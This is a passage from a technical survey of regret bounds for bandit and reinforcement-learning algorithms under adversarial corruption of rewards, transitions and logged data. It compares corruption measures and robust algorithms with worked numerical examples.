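Suppose that when the valuation is 1/2, the seller posts only two prices above 1/2 during the stretch. Each has a 1/8 chance of falling in a corrupted round, so the adversary hides both with probability about 1/64. If it does, the seller sees nothing unusual and keeps its prices at or below 1/2 for nearly all of the 8,000 rounds. It loses at least 1/2 in each of those rounds, for a regret of about 4,000, which is twice the number of corrupted rounds.

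The seller needs about seven tests in this stretch to reduce the chance of missing the higher valuation to one in a million, and on the order of log T tests to reduce it to 1/T. The adversary could have chosen any of about log T stretches, if each is a fixed multiple of the length of the one before. The seller has to run that many tests in nearly all of them, and each test loses 1/2 in revenue when the valuation really is 1/2, so the regret is of order log² T even without corruption.

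The argument depends on the seller not knowing C. A seller who knew that C was 0 in one world and 2,000 in the other could set different prices in the two worlds, even though the reports are the same. The argument also depends on the high confidence level, so it does not rule out expected regret of order C + log T.

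## Measuring corruption in linear and kernelized bandits

A service that recommends 10,000 restaurants cannot try each of them hundreds of times. It can instead describe each restaurant by a few features, such as price and distance, and assume that every feature contributes to the average reward in proportion to its size. This is a linear bandit. Each action is a vector a of d features, the learner does not know the weight vector θ*, and the action's mean reward is the inner product

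$$a^\top \theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i \theta^*_i .$$

The learner has to estimate d weights instead of 10,000 means. An ordinary K-armed bandit is the special case where d = K and each arm has its own feature, equal to 1 for that arm and 0 for the others.

Because actions share weights, one false reward can distort the learner's estimates for many actions. Suppose a learner has taken the action (1, 0) 100 times and the action (0, 1) four times, and estimates the first weight by averaging the 100 rewards and the second by averaging the four. If an adversary changes one of the four rewards by 1, the estimate of the second weight moves by 0.25. The estimated reward of (0.6, 0.8), an action the learner has never taken, then moves by 0.2. The same change to one of the other 100 rewards would move that estimate by only 0.006.

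Let V be the sum of the matrices a_i a_iᵀ over all past actions. Under least squares, a change of c to the reward of action a moves the estimate for action b by c·bᵀV⁻¹a. The damage depends on both the size of the change and how much data the learner has in the direction of a.

### Five measures of the total

Write ε_t(a) for the change to action a's mean reward in round t. Liu and colleagues classify earlier work on linear bandits by five measures of total corruption. Besides C_act and C_max, they list

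$$C_{\text{sq}} = \sqrt{T \sum_{t} \epsilon_t(a_t)^2}, \qquad C_{\text{sq},\infty} = \sqrt{T \sum_{t} \max_a \epsilon_t(a)^2}, \qquad C_{\text{ms}} = T \max_{t,a} |\epsilon_t(a)| .$$

Each measure is T times a type of average of the per-round changes. The table compares the measures over 10,000 rounds for an adversary that either picks 100 rounds and changes rewards by 1 in each, or changes rewards by 0.01 in every round. In both cases, it changes the rewards of all actions by the same amount.

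| Measure | Change counted in each round | Total | 100 rounds, changed by 1 | All rounds, changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_act | To the action taken | T × mean | 100 | 100 |
| C_max | Largest for any action | T × mean | 100 | 100 |
| C_sq | To the action taken | T × root mean square | 1,000 | 100 |
| C_sq,∞ | Largest for any action | T × root mean square | 1,000 | 100 |
| C_ms | Largest for any action | T × maximum | 10,000 | 100 |

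A mean is at most the root mean square, which is at most the maximum. C_act is therefore the smallest of the five, C_ms is the largest, and C_sq,∞ is at least as large as both C_max and C_sq. Either C_max or C_sq can be larger. In the burst of 100 rounds, C_max is a tenth of C_sq. If the adversary instead prepares a change of 1 in every round for an action the learner never takes, C_max is 10,000 and C_sq is 0.

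A bound that uses a smaller measure of corruption may be no better, because the bounds multiply their measures by different factors. With 25 features, regret without corruption is of order d√T = 2,500. Various algorithms achieve the following corruption terms, without constants and logarithms.

| Corruption term | 100 rounds, changed by 1 | All rounds, changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| d·C_act | 2,500 | 2,500 |
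| √d·C_sq | 5,000 | 500 |
| √d·C_max | 500 | 500 |
| √d·C_ms | 50,000 | 500 |

Before Liu and colleagues' work, the best terms were d·C_act and √d·C_sq. In this example, d·C_act is smaller for the burst and √d·C_sq is smaller for steady corruption. With more than 100 features, √d·C_sq would be smaller in both cases. The new term, √d·C_max, is no larger than either in this example. It does worse when the adversary prepares many changes that the learner never sees. With 25 features, it exceeds d·C_act once C_max is more than five times C_act.

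### Where the factors d and √d come from

The algorithm with the new term eliminates actions in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. Throughout an epoch, it draws actions from a single distribution p over the actions that remain. This distribution is a G-optimal design, which spreads the draws over all directions. With G denoting the average of aaᵀ under p, it guarantees bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every remaining action b. After an epoch of m rounds, corruption has moved the estimate for b by

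$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \epsilon_t(a_t)\; b^\top G^{-1} a_t .$$

The factor bᵀG⁻¹a_t is never larger than d, so the shift is at most d·C_act/m. Over the random draw of a_t, the mean square of this factor is bᵀG⁻¹b, so its average size is at most √d. If the adversary must commit before the draw, the expected shift is therefore at most √d·C_max/m. The algorithm widens its elimination threshold by whichever amount applies, for which it needs to know the budget. An action that wrongly survives can then cost about √d·C_max or d·C_act in the next epoch. There are about log T epochs, so Liu and colleagues obtain regret of order

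$$d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{d}\,C_{\max} \qquad\text{or}\qquad d\sqrt{T} + d\,C_{\text{act}},$$

up to logarithms.

No algorithm can improve either bound by more than logarithmic factors for every action set. The d√T term is necessary even without an adversary. An ordinary bandit with d arms is a special case of a d-dimensional linear bandit, so the K·C_act lower bound for ordinary bandits applies with K = d and makes the d·C_act term necessary too.

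Liu and colleagues take the lower bound of √d·C_max from Lattimore and colleagues (2020). The bound relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Let the actions be more than T such vectors, and let θ* be δ times one of them. That action has a mean reward of δ, and each of the others has a mean reward of at most about δ/√d, which gives the learner some information about which action is best. The adversary removes this information by moving the other means to 0. The learner then observes only noise until it happens to try the good action, so its regret is nearly δ in most rounds. The adversary uses only about δ/√d of its budget per round, so each unit of corruption adds about √d of regret.

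With separate arms, the rewards of other arms give no hints about the good arm, so the adversary has to corrupt the good arm's own rewards to hide it. This is why ordinary bandits allow a corruption term of order C_max without the factor √d. The difference also appears in the calculation for the elimination algorithm. If the learner draws uniformly from 25 separate arms, bᵀG⁻¹a_t equals 25 when it draws arm b and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, but the proof uses the root mean square, which is 5, or √d.

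As in ordinary bandits, a deterministic algorithm does no better when the budget limits C_max instead of C_act, so its corruption term is at least of order d·C_max. Earlier elimination algorithms for linear bandits specify only how often to take each action in an epoch, so a learner could take the actions in a fixed order. The algorithm in Liu and colleagues must instead make a fresh random draw of the action in every round.

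A deterministic algorithm can still achieve √d·C_sq. This is consistent with the lower bound, because if an adversary corrupts C rounds by one unit each, then C_sq is √(TC) and √d·C_sq is √(dTC), which exceeds dC whenever dC is below T.

### Giving uncertain samples less weight

Elimination assumes that the same actions stay available. In a linear contextual bandit the action set changes from round to round, as when only some restaurants have a free table. The standard algorithm for this setting is OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits"). It estimates the weights by regularized least squares and measures the uncertainty of an action x by

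$$u_k(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} x},$$

where Σ_k is the sum of the past matrices x_i x_iᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity. For a separate arm with n pulls, u is about 1/√n. OFUL takes the action with the highest value of estimated reward plus β·u_k(x). The radius β has to be large enough for the error in every estimate to be at most β times its uncertainty. On clean data, β of order √d suffices, the uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to order √(dT), and the product is d√T.

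Corrupting a reward can increase the required radius by up to the size of the change times the uncertainty of the action taken. Without further precautions, the learner can only bound that uncertainty by a constant. The radius must then grow to √d + C and the regret to d√T + C√(dT), where the budget C multiplies √T. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives an earlier algorithm whose bound is also multiplicative, of order Cd√T for a known limit on C_max.

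He and colleagues make the corruption term additive with an algorithm called CW-OFUL, for "confidence-weighted OFUL". It multiplies each observation's contribution to the least-squares fit by

$$w_k = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{u_k(x_k)}\right\},$$

where α is a constant and Σ_k now includes the weights. A sample from a poorly explored direction gets a low weight, whether or not its reward is false.

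The derivation has three steps, in which C stands for C_act.

1. A change of c to the k-th reward now adds at most |c|·w_k·u_k(x_k) to the radius, which is at most α|c|. All the corruption together adds at most αC, so a radius of order √d + αC suffices.
2. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties still add up to at most order √(dT). In the remaining rounds, w_k·u_k = α, so u_k = w_k·u_k²/α. A standard result limits the sum of w_k·u_k² to order d, ignoring logarithms, so these uncertainties add up to at most order d/α.
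3. Regret is at most of order the radius times the total uncertainty:

$$\left(\sqrt{d} + \alpha C\right)\left(\sqrt{dT} + \frac{d}{\alpha}\right).$$

A smaller α reduces the effect of the corruption but discards more genuine information. Choosing α = √d/C makes the first bracket 2√d and the second √(dT) + √d·C, which gives a bound of order d√T + dC. If every gap is at least Δ, He and colleagues also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

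With d = 25 features and a corruption budget of C = 100, α is 0.05. The first sample in an unexplored direction has an uncertainty of about 1, so it gets a weight of 0.05. If the learner kept taking the same action, the weight would reach 1 after about 760 samples. Over T = 1 million rounds, the additive expression d√T + dC is 27,500. The multiplicative expression Cd√T is 2.5 million, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

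Click probabilities are not quite linear in the features, because they have to stay between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues extend the weights to generalized linear models, in which the mean reward is an increasing function of the inner product. They also allow some observations to be more precise than others. A click rate averaged over 1,000 views is more precise than one averaged over 10, so a learner would normally give it more weight. But the more precise rate may be just as easy to falsify, so their algorithm limits the influence of every observation in poorly explored directions, however precise it is. Their corruption term is of order d(1 + κ)C, where κ is the reciprocal of the function's smallest slope. In a logistic model with click probabilities as low as 1%, κ is about 100. Their lower bound is of order dC, which leaves open whether the dependence on κ is necessary.

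### Misspecification as corruption

A linear model may be slightly wrong even with uncorrupted data, which is called misspecification. Suppose the true mean reward f(a) differs from the linear prediction aᵀθ by at most ε for every action. The learner then receives the same data as in an exactly linear bandit where an adversary changes every mean by up to ε in every round. The measure C_ms comes from this setting and equals εT here. Since f is the true mean reward, it makes sense to evaluate the learner by f. Using the linear rewards instead changes the regret by at most 2εT.

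Bounds with √d are better suited to steady corruption of this kind. The best possible misspecification term is of order √d·εT, and the lower bound above with the erased hints is an example of misspecification. CW-OFUL treats the error as a corruption budget of C = εT and gets d·εT. With 25 features, a model error of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions are 500 and 2,500. He et al. leave open whether their algorithm can achieve the best rates for both misspecification and corruption at once.

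A model is often accurate for good actions and poor for bad ones, because people have put more effort into modelling the options they actually use. Liu and colleagues study this case under the condition

$$|f(a) - a^\top\theta| \le \rho\,\Delta(a),$$

where Δ(a) is the action's gap. Each time the learner takes an action, the corruption is then at most ρ times the regret from that action, so C_act is at most ρ times the total regret R. Substituting this into a bound of order d√T + d·C_act gives, without constants,

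$$R \le d\sqrt{T} + d\rho R .$$

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), then R is at most 2d√T, so the misspecification only doubles the bound. This argument needs C_act because C_max counts the model's worst errors in every round, even if the learner has stopped taking the actions where they occur. The full proof must also account for the learner not knowing C_act in advance.

Liu and colleagues also give a specialized algorithm that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and prove that sublinear regret is impossible if ρ exceeds this by more than a logarithmic factor. This disproves an earlier conjecture that a constant ρ would be acceptable in any dimension.

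### Corruption that is linear in the action

If roadworks make every trip slower, the reward of each restaurant may fall in proportion to its distance. This change is linear in the action, since it replaces θ* with another vector θ_t. Fake reviews of a single restaurant usually cause a nonlinear change. A linear change that doesn't affect the rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) can't affect the reward of (0.6, 0.8) either, but fake reviews can lower only the reward of (0.6, 0.8).

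Linear corruption is easier to handle because the altered rewards form an adversarial linear bandit, in which the weight vector may change arbitrarily from round to round. Algorithms for that problem have observed regret of order d√T for any sequence of vectors, and converting to true regret adds at most 2C_max, so the corruption term has no factor of √d. Zhao and colleagues describe a bound of the form d√T + C by Lee and colleagues (2021) that assumes linear corruption, and they call the assumption strong.

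With separate arms, each arm has its own weight, so every change to the rewards is linear. The lower bound for the d·C_act term uses separate arms, so restricting corruption to linear changes cannot improve that term.

Arbitrary corruption takes away the guarantee on observed regret, so adversarial linear bandits need new algorithms. Liu and colleagues prove regret of order d√T + √d·C_max for adversarial linear bandits, but only √(d³T) + d·C_act when the budget limits C_act. In October 2026, Qiwei Di and Quanquan Gu removed the extra √d from the leading term in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. For K actions their bound is of order

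$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + d\,C_{\text{act}},$$

and for general bounded action sets it is d√T + d·C_act, both up to logarithms.

The new algorithm gives each action a radius that never decreases, to limit the extra damage that an after-choice adversary can do through rarely drawn actions. It constructs the reward estimates so that a change of size c moves an action's estimate by at most 3c times that action's radius, whichever action the learner drew. Over the whole game, corruption can therefore lower the best action's estimated total reward by at most 3C times that action's final radius. The algorithm offsets this by favoring actions in proportion to their radii. The regret this adds depends on how fast the radii grow for the actions the learner is likely to take, and totals order dC, ignoring logarithms. Di and Gu report that two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core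 design and the main proof strategy.

The result settles the rate but does not give an efficient algorithm for continuous action sets. The learner replaces such a set with a fine grid, which could contain about 10¹⁵⁷ points for 25 features and a million rounds. Even with a short list of actions, the learner must solve a difficult optimization problem in every round.

The best corruption terms for a known budget show that the theory has a gap when action sets change over time. The rest of the regret is of order d√T in each row.

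| Weight vector | Action set | Budget limits C_max | Budget limits C_act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | √d·C_max | d·C_act |
| Changing | Fixed | √d·C_max | d·C_act |
| Fixed | Changing | Between √d·C_max and d·C_max | d·C_act |

The upper bound of d·C_max in the last row comes from CW-OFUL, which is deterministic. Any algorithm that closes the gap must randomize, since a fixed action set is a special case of a changing one. Di and Gu leave even the rate in C_act to future work for the case where both the weight vector and the action set change.

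The gap may not matter when action sets change at random. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* reduces the problem to one with a fixed action set when the changing sets follow a Markov chain that mixes quickly. For each possible weight vector, the reduction averages the best available action over the long-run distribution of action sets and treats these averages as the fixed actions. The paper proposes using this reduction to extend methods for corruption and misspecification from fixed to changing action sets.

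### Corruption of a smooth function

Some problems, such as tuning the settings of a machine, have a continuum of actions and no linear model. A kernelized bandit assumes the mean reward is a smooth function f, so similar settings have similar mean rewards. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how similar two settings are, and a bound B on the norm of f limits how irregular f can be. The learner uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random functions, to compute an estimate μ(x) of the mean reward and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x.

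In *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020), the adversary chooses a function c_t in each round that assigns a corruption to every setting x, before the learner draws a setting from its distribution. C_max is the sum over rounds of the largest |c_t(x)| across all settings. The function c_t need not be smooth, and a spike at a few settings uses as much of the budget as an equally large change at every setting.

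As in linear bandits, a false reward for one setting also distorts the estimates for similar ones. In one illustration, an adversary with a budget of 3.5 lowers the rewards near the best setting by a third of the maximum. The standard algorithm, GP-UCB, then stops sampling anywhere in that region and settles on a worse local peak.

The proposed defense again widens the confidence intervals. With a suitable scaling, corruption moves the estimate at x by at most C·σ(x), so the learner adds C to the multiplier of σ(x). For a known budget, this gives regret of order

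$$C\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T} .$$

The maximum information gain γ_T measures how much T observations can reveal about f. For a linear function it is of order d, ignoring logarithms, so the corruption term becomes C√(dT), the same as for OFUL without weights. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, γ_T is of order (log T)^{d+1}, where d is now the number of settings to tune. Over 10,000 rounds, √(γ_T T) is about 900 for one setting and 2,800 for two, leaving out constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a corruption budget of about 11 units for one setting, or 4 for two, makes the bound trivial.

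Bogunovic and colleagues argue that some linear dependence on C is unavoidable, but they do not claim that C must be multiplied by √(γ_T T). Later work suggests that this factor is often unnecessary. According to Di and Gu, Ye and colleagues (2023) extended uncertainty weighting to nonlinear function classes, and Kim and colleagues list an additive bound from the paper by Ye and colleagues.

Lipschitz bandits make the weaker assumption that the mean rewards of two actions differ by no more than the distance between the actions. The pricing problem that Kang and colleagues study is the one-dimensional case. Here too the budget C_max counts the largest change to any action's reward, but the learner can limit corruption's effect to the affected parts of the action space by dividing the space into cells and estimating the reward in each cell separately.

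With m cells along each of d dimensions, m^d cells take the place of the K prices in the earlier calculation, and the loss from missing the best action is about T/m. If the adversary acts before the draw, running EXP3.P on the cells adds √(m^d T) + C_max, up to logarithms. The best choice of m gives a total of order T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} + C_max, so the dimension does not affect the corruption term. If the budget limits C_act, corruption instead adds about m^d·C_act. Balancing this against T/m gives a term of order

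$$C_{\text{act}}^{1/(d+1)}\; T^{d/(d+1)} .$$

For a budget of 100 and a million rounds, this rises from 10,000 in the pricing problem to about 46,000 in two dimensions and 100,000 in three.

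## Measuring corruption in Markov decision processes

The size of a false reward is obvious, but the harm from a false transition depends on what the wrong state is worth over the rest of the episode. Papers on episodic reinforcement learning measure this harm in different units, so a regret bound of √T + C may guarantee different things in different papers.

### Three units

Lykouris and colleagues let C be the number of corrupted episodes, so an episode adds one to C whether the adversary changes a single reward slightly or replaces the whole process. As described in the first section, their adversary commits to its corruption before each episode, knowing the learner's randomized policy but not the random draw.

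This unit suits a chatbot that learns from its conversations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that a malicious user controls both the rewards and the transitions for a whole conversation.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of the changes instead. If episode t has mean rewards r_t and transition probabilities P_t in place of r and P, it adds

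$$c^r_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} |r_t(s,a,h) - r(s,a)|, \qquad c^p_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \|P_t(\cdot|s,a,h) - P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1$$

to two separate totals, C^r and C^p. The double bars add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, which gives twice the total variation distance. The paper considers an adversary that commits before it sees which deterministic policy the learner has drawn, and a "cheated" adversary that sees the policy first, or even reacts to each state and action during the episode.

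Wei and colleagues combine rewards and transitions into one number through the Bellman backup, which is the reward for one step plus the expected later value:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here V assigns a later value to every state. The paper divides all rewards by H, so that a whole episode is worth at most 1. If the adversary changes the backup from 𝒯 to 𝒯_t, the episode adds

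$$c_t = H \cdot \max_{s,a}\; \max_{0 \le V \le 1} |(\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}_tV)(s,a)|.$$

The measure includes a factor of H because an error in the backup can recur at each of the H steps. The adversary chooses its changes based on the history of earlier episodes, before the learner draws a policy. Like C_max in bandits, this measure and the sums of Chen and colleagues count the largest change over all states and actions, whether or not the learner visits them.

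### What a transition is worth in rewards

Suppose two distributions over next states, P and P′, have a total variation distance of δ. They agree on 1 − δ of the probability, so they can differ only in where they put the remaining δ. If the later values of all states lie in an interval of length R, then

$$\left|\sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') - \sum_{s'} P'(s')V(s')\right| \le \delta R .$$

After step h, H − h rewards remain, each between 0 and 1, so R is at most H − h. A shift of δ therefore changes the expected later value by at most δ(H − h), which is below δH.

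Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down, and 0 afterwards. Without a breakdown, the total reward over an episode of H = 20 steps is 20. If an adversary adds a 0.1 probability of breakdown right after step 1, the expected total falls by 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Corrupting a single reward could lower the total by at most 1. Adding the same breakdown probability right after step 19 lowers the expected total by only 0.1, because only one reward remains.

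If the adversary adds this risk after every step, the per-step limits add up to 0.1 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 19. The actual loss is about 11.2, because the machine can break down only once.

The exchange rate is lower when the later values are close together. In the two-step treatment from the first section, the only reward is a 1 for remission at the end, so R is 1. Making drug A look no better than drug B requires a shift of 0.4, which changes the expected value by 0.4.

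Chen and colleagues prove a version of this limit for whole episodes, in which corruption changes the value of any policy by at most c^r + H·c^p. For the single shift in the machine example, c^p is 0.2 and the limit is 4. This is about twice the true effect, mainly because c^p is twice the total variation distance.

### Converting between units

The table shows how much one episode adds under each measure when H is 20 and the original rewards lie between 0 and 1. The last column uses the rewards divided by 20.

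| Change during the episode | Episode count | C^r | C^p | Bellman measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards fall from 1 to 0 at one step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards fall from 1 to 0 at every step | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Transitions shift by δ = 0.1 at one step | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Transitions shift by δ = 0.1 at every step | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The adversary replaces everything | 1 | up to 20 | up to 40 | up to 21 |

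The Bellman measure multiplies the corruption at the worst step by H, so it does not depend on how many steps the adversary changes. Its maximum for one episode is H + 1, although Wei and colleagues use a looser bound of 2H.

An adversary that replaces 50 whole episodes therefore has a C of 50 under Lykouris and colleagues' definition but up to 1,050 under Wei and colleagues' definition. Using 50 in Wei and colleagues' bound could understate the corruption term by a factor of up to 21. The regret needs converting too, because a regret of 1 in the scaled problem is a regret of 20 in the original rewards.

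A bound in terms of the Bellman measure always implies one in terms of the number of corrupted episodes, with an extra factor of about H. The reverse fails when errors are small and frequent. For example, if every one of a million episodes has a transition shift of 0.001, the episode count is a million, which is too large for any useful guarantee, but the Bellman total is only 20,000.

### From C√T to √T + C

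Lykouris and colleagues define regret by comparing the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode's process, corrupted or not. This differs from true regret by at most H per corrupted episode, or CH in total. They show that a loss of this order is unavoidable, because in each of the first C episodes the adversary can set the reward to 0 for every action except the one the learner is least likely to take. The later papers on corrupted rewards and transitions mostly use true regret.

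Their algorithm adapts the layered subsampling method from bandits. Its layers combine elimination with optimism, as in UCB, because elimination alone does not work in an MDP. For example, if a reward appears only after 20 correct choices between two actions, a learner that picks uniformly among the remaining actions finds it about once in a million episodes.

A second difficulty is that a fast layer misled by corruption may keep visiting states that the slow layers never reach, so the slow layers have no data to correct it. The algorithm solves this by occasionally switching mid-episode to a slower layer, which continues from whatever state the fast layer has reached.

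The confidence intervals also have to be wider than in a bandit. One corrupted episode can contain up to H visits to the same state and action, and each false next state can move the estimated value by up to H/N after N visits. The bandit margin of C/n becomes CH²/N. Ignoring logarithms and factors of S, A and H, the resulting regret is of order

$$(1 + C)\,\min\{G, \sqrt{T}\} + C^2 ,$$

where G adds up the inverse gaps of the suboptimal actions, plus a term for the smallest gap.

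Chen and colleagues made the dependence on √T additive by treating each policy as an arm in BARBAR. Their learner stores the transitions it observes and combines them into simulated episodes for other policies, so it does not have to try every policy separately. The number of real episodes then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and this logarithm is about 35 for the 10¹⁵ policies in the first section's example. The algorithm is not practical because the computation still has to go through all the policies.

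With enough transition corruption, the stored data may keep failing to cover the policies. The learner then abandons the epoch and restarts it, and the corruption that caused the failure accounts for the wasted episodes. An adversary can exploit these restarts. It first corrupts an epoch without interrupting it, which leaves the learner with wrong estimates of the gaps, and then forces the next epoch to restart again and again with those estimates. This is why the bound contains a product:

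$$\min\{1/\Delta, \sqrt{T}\} + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r).$$

If the adversary changes only rewards, C^p is zero and the corruption term is C^r. Against the cheated adversary, the paper proves a bound of order √T + (C^r)² + (C^p)². The exponent 2 is the smallest possible in a bound that keeps the √T term, as in bandits with an unknown budget and after-choice corruption.

Wei and colleagues removed the quadratic term for before-choice adversaries with their model-selection reduction. For tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions, they obtain

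$$\min\{1/\Delta, \sqrt{T}\} + C$$

without knowing C. According to the paper, this matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) in the worst case. The table below compares the three bounds over a million episodes when the gaps are too small to help. It treats S, A and H as constants, so it also ignores the conversion between units.

| Corruption C | (1 + C)√T + C² | √T + C² | √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
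| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 101,000 |

The result is less complete for problems with large gaps. Δ is now the difference in value between the best and second-best policies, which can be much smaller than any gap between actions. Suppose the learner reaches some state in 1% of episodes, and a wrong action there lowers the expected return by 0.2. A policy that makes only this mistake has a value 0.002 below the best policy's, so 1/Δ is at least 500, whereas the inverse of the action's gap is 5. Wei and colleagues left open whether a learner can achieve min{G, √T} + C when the adversary corrupts both rewards and transitions.

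More is possible if the transitions stay fixed. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives a regret bound of order U + √(UC), where U is the regret bound without corruption, for a learner that sees only the total loss of each episode. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves the same form, plus smaller terms, with

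$$U = \frac{H^2 S^4 A \log^2 T}{\Delta_{\min}} .$$

These bounds resemble the Tsallis-INF bound on observed regret, and converting them to true regret gives order U + C. The dependence on S makes U very large. With ten states, two actions, H = 20 and a smallest gap of 0.1, the bound is vacuous for about the first two billion episodes, even ignoring constants.

Observed regret also helps when the adversary changes transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) describes a 2023 regret bound of order √K + C^P over K episodes, where C^P is the transition corruption. The regret is measured against a benchmark policy that also faces the corrupted process. The bound needs no separate term for corrupted losses, for the same reason that EXP3's bound on observed regret holds for any rewards.

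### Large state spaces

When there are too many states to list, the learner estimates values with a class of functions, such as linear functions of d features or neural networks. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the weighting in CW-OFUL to this setting. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a function to targets of the form

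$$y = r + f(s'),$$

where f is the estimated value from the next step onward. A false reward and a false next state both appear as an error in y, which makes the Bellman backup a natural measure of corruption here.

Their measure differs from that of Wei and colleagues in two ways. It counts the change only at the state and action that the learner visits, so the adversary may act after the learner chooses. It also keeps a separate total for each of the H steps and requires every total to be at most ζ. The formal definition requires this for any sequence of visits, but a footnote explains that the actual sequence is enough when regret is measured without the corruption. If later values are between 0 and 1 and H is 20, a transition shift of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total for its step, while the same shift adds 2 in the measure of Wei and colleagues.

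For a known ζ, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T H D \log N} + \zeta D ,$$

where log N measures the size of the function class. D is the sum over the H steps of the eluder dimension, roughly the longest list of state-action pairs in which the earlier values never determine the next one. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, D is about Hd and the corruption term is ζHd. The factor of H that the measure leaves out therefore returns in the bound.

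Wei and colleagues had earlier obtained a bound of √T + C_sq,∞ for a broader family of function classes. C_sq,∞ is the root-mean-square measure from the previous section, and it is much larger than C_max for short attacks. Their algorithm is also computationally intractable in general, while the algorithm by Ye and colleagues is efficient whenever the weighted regression can be solved efficiently.

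If ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues use the same methods as in bandits. They guess that ζ is √T against an after-choice adversary, and they use the model-selection reduction, which keeps the additive bound, against a before-choice adversary.

### A fraction of the episodes

In the policy-gradient paper by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can corrupt up to a fraction ε of all episodes. In these episodes, it sees each state, action, reward and next state, and can then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state. The learner's goal is to find one good policy by the end. Rewards t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, so 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95, takes the place of H.

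Zhang and colleagues prove that every learner, however much data it has, can fail with probability at least 1/4 to get within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best value. To see why, suppose the first action decides whether the rest of the episode gives a reward of 1 per step or nothing. Action A succeeds half the time, while action B succeeds with probability (1 + ε)/2 in one world and (1 − ε)/2 in the other. By reversing the outcome in about a fraction ε/2 of the episodes that use B, the adversary makes both actions succeed half the time in both worlds, so the learner must choose wrongly in one of them. It then loses about ε/2 times the horizon, which for ε = 1% and γ = 0.95 is about 0.1 out of a possible 20.

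The known upper bounds are much weaker. If false rewards lie between 0 and 1, natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the policy using estimated action values, gets within order √ε of the best value. A fraction ε of false episodes produces a mean squared error of order ε in the estimates, and the loss in value grows with the square root of that error. A version that filters outliers handles unbounded rewards but only gets within order ε^{1/4} of the best value. Neither method requires knowing ε, but both require starting states and actions that cover those the best policy reaches. Without that coverage, the paper's guarantee weakens to order d²ε^{1/7} and requires knowing ε.

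These rates omit large powers of the horizon. For a tabular MDP with two actions and ideal starting states, the bound for bounded rewards is √(2ε/(1 − γ)⁵), ignoring constants. At γ = 0.95, this is below the maximum value of 20 only if fewer than one episode in 16,000 is corrupt.

In experiments, the filtering method did far better than this. The attack reversed the sign of the rewards in 1% of the episodes in six simulated robot tasks and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy-gradient algorithm failed completely, and in a demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with it learned to run backwards. The filtering version performed about as well as the standard algorithm does on clean data, but this attack is simple, and a more subtle one might be harder to filter out.

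The additive bound for tabular problems also applies when a constant fraction of episodes is corrupted. If the adversary corrupts εT episodes, C is at most about HεT, so the average regret per episode eventually becomes of order ε, up to factors of S, A and H. This improves on √ε, but the bound assumes that the adversary commits before each episode and keeps rewards within their usual range.

The fraction of episodes that contain an error can be much larger than the fraction of corrupted steps. If each step is independently corrupted with probability 1% and episodes have H = 20 steps, about 18% of episodes contain an error. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* studies a process without episodes, so the fraction has to refer to individual observations. Its algorithm builds robust estimates of the Bellman backup from these correlated observations.

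### A fraction of logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed log and cannot collect more data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers a log of N records, each with a state, action, reward and next state. The adversary inspects the clean log and replaces up to εN records with arbitrary ones.

The error floor now grows with the number of state-action pairs. Suppose there are 20 pairs, 100,000 records and ε = 1%. At least one pair has at most 5,000 records, and the adversary can put all 1,000 false records there. At least 20% of that pair's data is then false, which can move its average reward by 0.2. If another action's reward lies halfway between the observed and the true average, the learner cannot tell which action is better, and a wrong choice loses 0.1 in reward. A learner that repeats this choice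 for 20 steps loses 2 out of a possible 20.

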